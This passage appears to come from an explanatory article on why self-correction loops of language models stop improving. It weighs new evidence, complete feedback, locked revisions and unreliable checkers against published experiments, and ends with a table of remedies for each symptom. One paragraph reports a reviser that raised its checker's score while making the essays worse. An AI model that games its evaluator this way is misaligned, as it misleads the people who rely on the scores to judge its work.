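| Revision adds errors | Small gain, then a new plateau | Some gain, then a new plateau | Accuracy rises | Same plateau | Yes, as claims turn from right to wrong and back |
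| The checker is unreliable | Gain only if the checker reads the evidence correctly | Accuracy rises | Little gain, and missed errors stay in | A different curve | Yes if false alarms continue, no if the checker accepts everything |

Suppose the Apollo text has stopped improving and still says "Atlantic". New evidence would be a page the checker hasn't seen. Complete feedback would be a person's list of every remaining error and its correction. Software would lock accepted claims by undoing any change the reviser made to them. An independent judge would be a person or a second model that scores the drafts using its own sources and sends the reviser no comments.

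Complete feedback should restart the gains whether the old feedback had run out or the old checker was wrong, so telling these two explanations apart also requires checking some of the old comments by hand.

### New evidence

The closest thing to a test of new evidence comes from a system that looks for tables instead of correcting text. In *TableSeek*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models search a collection of 637 tables for the one that answers a question. The model writes a set of search patterns, the system ranks the tables by how many patterns they match, and the model inspects the top results. It then either picks a table or writes new patterns and searches again. Many tables cover the right topic without containing the answer, and the right one may use unexpected labels, such as "Seat of Government" for a capital city.

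The table shows how often the right table ranked first, as a share of 209 questions.

| Model | Before any new search | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.201 | 0.301 | 0.392 by round 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.306 | 0.349 | 0.368 by round 5 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.062 | 0.206 | 0.225 by round 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.153 | 0.158 | Within 0.005 of round 1 |

Qwen3-30B went from about 42 questions to 82, and almost half of that gain came after round 1. Two runs of this model differed by four questions at the same round, so changes between individual rounds mean little, but the gain of 19 questions after round 1 is much larger than that difference.

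Qwen3-4B had the same tables and search tool but answered only one more question correctly. To improve, a model therefore needs a source with unused evidence and has to write a query that finds it. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since GLM-Z1 has 32 billion parameters and made nearly all its progress in the first round.

Tian and colleagues also switched the model's two options on and off separately for Qwen3-30B, with a limit of ten steps per question. "Table found" is the share of questions that the system tried to answer from the right table at least once. The F1 score compares the final answers with the reference answers.

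| What the model could do | Table found | F1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither option | 0.268 | 0.195 | 5.0 |
| Choose among the first results | 0.278 | 0.202 | 5.8 |
| Search again | 0.536 | 0.398 | 8.2 |
| Both | 0.507 | 0.361 | 6.2 |

Going over the first results again gained about two questions, while new searches doubled the number of tables found. We would expect this if a loop stalls for lack of new evidence.

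Even with perfect evidence, performance has a limit that depends on the model. When given the right table, Qwen3-30B scored 0.734 and Qwen3-4B scored only 0.270. The smaller model was bad at both finding the table and using it, so better searches alone would not have made it perform well.

All of this measures retrieval success, not factual errors. TableSeek has no draft to correct, and a loop that finds the right page could still fail to fix the errors in a draft.

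In a smaller experiment, *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding* (DeVilling, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revised their own answers over ten passes, in 144 runs covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The loop normally had no outside information, but in one condition the third pass included a single outside check, such as a calculation or a looked-up fact.

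Without the check, the share of the text that changed fell from 0.193 in early passes to 0.087 in late ones, and wrong answers often stayed wrong. DeVilling calls this pattern the Mirror Loop. The check raised the amount of change by 28%, and the text kept changing somewhat afterwards.

This is weak evidence about accuracy because the 28% measures change in the text, not whether the text is true. The post doesn't report how many answers the check corrected. It also includes no test of an irrelevant message at the third pass, which might have changed the text just as much.

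A text can also start changing again without improving, as mostly happened when Jiang and colleagues deleted old drafts from the prompt in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*.

### Complete feedback and independent scores

Experiments that gave models complete or near-complete feedback have had mixed results. In RefineBench, the best models came close to full marks, but the models in *Feedback Friction* levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues considered attainable. Because the result depends on the reviser and the task, a loop's designer has to run this test on the model that will do the revising.

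It also helps to run the test for long enough. The researchers behind *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* took 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions and continued them for up to 32, with a full list of violations each time. Only 12 succeeded. Ten of these were among the 24 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, which had evidently just been slow. Four of the other models had one success in 96 runs between them, so for them the flat stretch was close to a true plateau. (The sixth model, Gemma 2 9B, exceeded its input limit in most of its runs.)

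An independent judge's scores are useful when compared with the loop's own scores for the same saved drafts. If the loop's score is flat but the judge's is still rising, the loop's checker may be flagging correct claims as errors. If the loop's score rises while the judge's falls, the reviser is raising the checker's score but making the text worse, as happened when GPT-3.5 revised essays scored by a judge running on the same model. If both are flat, accuracy has probably stopped improving, though the checker and the judge can make the same mistakes if they rely on the same web pages.

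### Locked and gated revisions

Leaving correct answers unchanged helped in CRITIC, but that variant used the reference answers to identify which ones were correct. A system in real use doesn't have reference answers, so it needs another way to identify them.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested a system that makes this decision on mathematics problems. A small network, the gate, estimates whether each solution is right. If it flags a solution as possibly wrong, the system keeps the text up to a chosen paragraph, discards the rest and adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." The model then finishes the solution again, without any information about what might be wrong.

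The researchers compared two rules for accepting rewrites over three rounds, using the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The gated rule accepted a rewrite only if it raised the gate's score, and stopped once an answer repeated. The other rule accepted every rewrite. They measured accuracy against known answers rather than by the gate's score.

The first round produced most of the improvement under both rules. After that round, the gated rule was ahead with both models, so blocking bad rewrites helped. But further rounds did not improve accuracy under the gated rule, and sometimes lowered it slightly. When every rewrite was accepted, the smaller model kept improving, while the larger one peaked in round 2 and declined slightly in round 3.

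If new errors had caused the plateau, the gated rule should have kept accuracy rising. However, this rule also stopped sooner, which confounds the comparison. Rejecting a rewrite does no harm, but accepting one gives the next round a new starting point, even if the rewrite is no better.

The paper's one-round results give a rough estimate of how often revision breaks correct solutions. Averaged over four models, 37.3% of solutions were correct before revision. Accuracy rose to 55.9% when the system revised only the wrong solutions, and to 55.2% when it revised all of them. Revising the correct solutions therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. That is about 2% of the correct solutions, so the keep rate was about 0.98. The fix rate, the share of wrong solutions that revision corrected, was 18.6 / 62.7, or about 0.30.

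With those rates, the ceiling formula gives 94%, and a second round should add another 12 points. The actual gains shrank much faster, so the fix rate probably fell after the first round. (The test over three rounds used only two of the four models, so the match is approximate.)

One likely reason is that many of the original solutions hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Asking the model to be concise can fix that problem once, but it does little to correct a mistake in reasoning. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the length limit, revision no longer gave the two Qwen3 models any advantage over writing more solutions from scratch.

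All these tests accepted or rejected whole solutions. Locking individual claims in a long text would be more precise, but it would also lock in any error the checker missed.

### Balance or silence

Accuracy can stay flat because each round introduces as many errors as it fixes, or because revision has stopped changing claims. Counting the claims that switch between true and false each round tells the two apart. At the ceiling in the earlier example, about nine claims in every hundred still switch each round, whereas none would if revision had stopped changing them.

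*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* describes how quickly a text can go silent. GPT-5.5 edited 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with no outside comments and an instruction to preserve every claim. The researchers counted the single-character edits between successive versions and divided by the length of the longer one. At the model's default temperature, the average change followed this curve closely:

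change in round t + 1 ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first round changed about 6.6% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%. The changes leveled off at 0.7%, and the amount above that level shrank by about 60% each round. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 44% of the abstracts still changed in the tenth round.

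A text that the model returns unchanged rules out a balance of fixes and losses, but small changes that persist from round to round do not. In a text of 1,500 characters, a 0.7% change is about ten characters. Changing "Atlantic" to "Pacific" takes six single-character edits, and changing "24 July" to "26 July" takes one, so facts can change while the text looks almost stable. To tell whether fixes and losses are balanced or have both stopped, one has to compare the claims in successive drafts rather than the characters.

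Changes in a text can also be mistaken for changes in its accuracy, since the wording can change a lot without any claim becoming true or false. ISQA writes a new summary each round, so its wording changes even when its facts don't. The prompt also affects how much the wording changes. The one for GPT-5.5 warned against unnecessary paraphrasing, which must have helped the abstracts stabilize.

Some texts also keep returning to earlier drafts. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 8% to 14% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, ended in a repeating cycle of two, three or four drafts. A rule that stops the loop when changes become small might never detect such a cycle, but comparing each draft with all the earlier ones would detect one.

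The checker's latest comments help to distinguish three explanations for errors that remain after repeated revision. If the comments are correct and keep repeating, the reviser is not applying them. If the checker has no comments but the text still contains errors, the checker either lacks the evidence to detect them or has misread it.

### Changing two things at once

A plateau can have two causes at once, in which case changing one thing at a time gives misleading results. Suppose 60% of a text's claims are true at first, and the checker has evidence about only half of the claims. The reviser leaves the other half alone. In the half with evidence, the fix rate is 0.40 and the keep rate is 0.95, as before. The table shows where accuracy would settle.

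| | Accepted claims unlocked | Accepted claims locked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on half the claims | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Evidence on all the claims | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Locking alone adds 6 points and new evidence alone adds 14, but together they add 26. Someone who tested only locking might conclude that damage hardly matters, even though it would become the main obstacle once the evidence improved.

Several experiments vary two factors, but not these two. Long and colleagues varied both the reviser and the source of feedback, and TableSeek combined new searches with choosing among results.

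*Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared people and models as revisers and also varied the source of the draft. No reviser received new information for the second attempt. On the mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while Claude 3.5's fell from 82.9% to 81.5%. People's film ratings also improved on average, while every model's got worse. When people revised models' answers, they almost always corrected at least as many errors as they introduced, but models made one another's film ratings worse in nearly every pairing.

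People had the same information and still improved, perhaps because they put more effort into the second attempt. A lack of new information therefore can't be the whole reason that models gain nothing from rereading.

*DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for testing scientific reasoning, includes a plan for a cleaner comparison. In two groups of runs, a model makes a proposal and revises it once, with the same evidence, prompt style and output limits, but only one group includes a verifier's account of what the first proposal implies. The plan is to test an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and three models trained on verified revisions, which varies the reviser as well as the feedback, and to count new errors as well as successes. Because each run has only one revision, the comparison can't show whether gains level off over repeated rounds.

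None of these experiments combines two of the changes in the opening table over several rounds on a factual text. Such a test would need four versions of one revision loop, all starting from the same stalled drafts, and a judge that was not used in the revisions.

### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Someone running a loop can often narrow down the cause without a full experiment, provided the system saves every draft and every comment.

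| Symptom at the plateau | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The checker has no evidence on many claims, or keeps finding the same pages | Feedback has run out | New queries or sources |
| Correct comments repeat and the text stays the same | The reviser doesn't act on them | A stronger reviser, or feedback that states the correct fact |
| The reviser fixes flagged claims, but other claims go missing or become false | Revision adds errors | Locked text, with edits only to flagged passages |
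| A person finds many mistaken flags, or many errors in accepted claims | The checker is unreliable | A second checker |
| An independent judge finds few errors, and new drafts differ only in wording | Little is left to fix | Stopping |

Testing the checker first makes sense because every other remedy depends on it. When a flag is wrong, a better reviser is more likely to make the wrong change, and locking accepted claims preserves any errors among them. Reading 30 flags by hand is enough to distinguish a checker that is right nine times in ten from one that is right half the time. Accepted claims need a larger sample because errors among them are rarer. The second checker should be a different model, not another run of the first.

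If the checker is sound, the next thing to try is new evidence. A different query is easy to run, and TableSeek suggests that it can help far more than rereading the old results. If the system already has the right page and the error remains, more searching won't help, and the effort is better spent on the reviser.

It is also right to stop revising when accuracy is falling and no one has found the cause. An earlier draft may then be better than the latest one, as the results from the Advanced Photon Source suggest.
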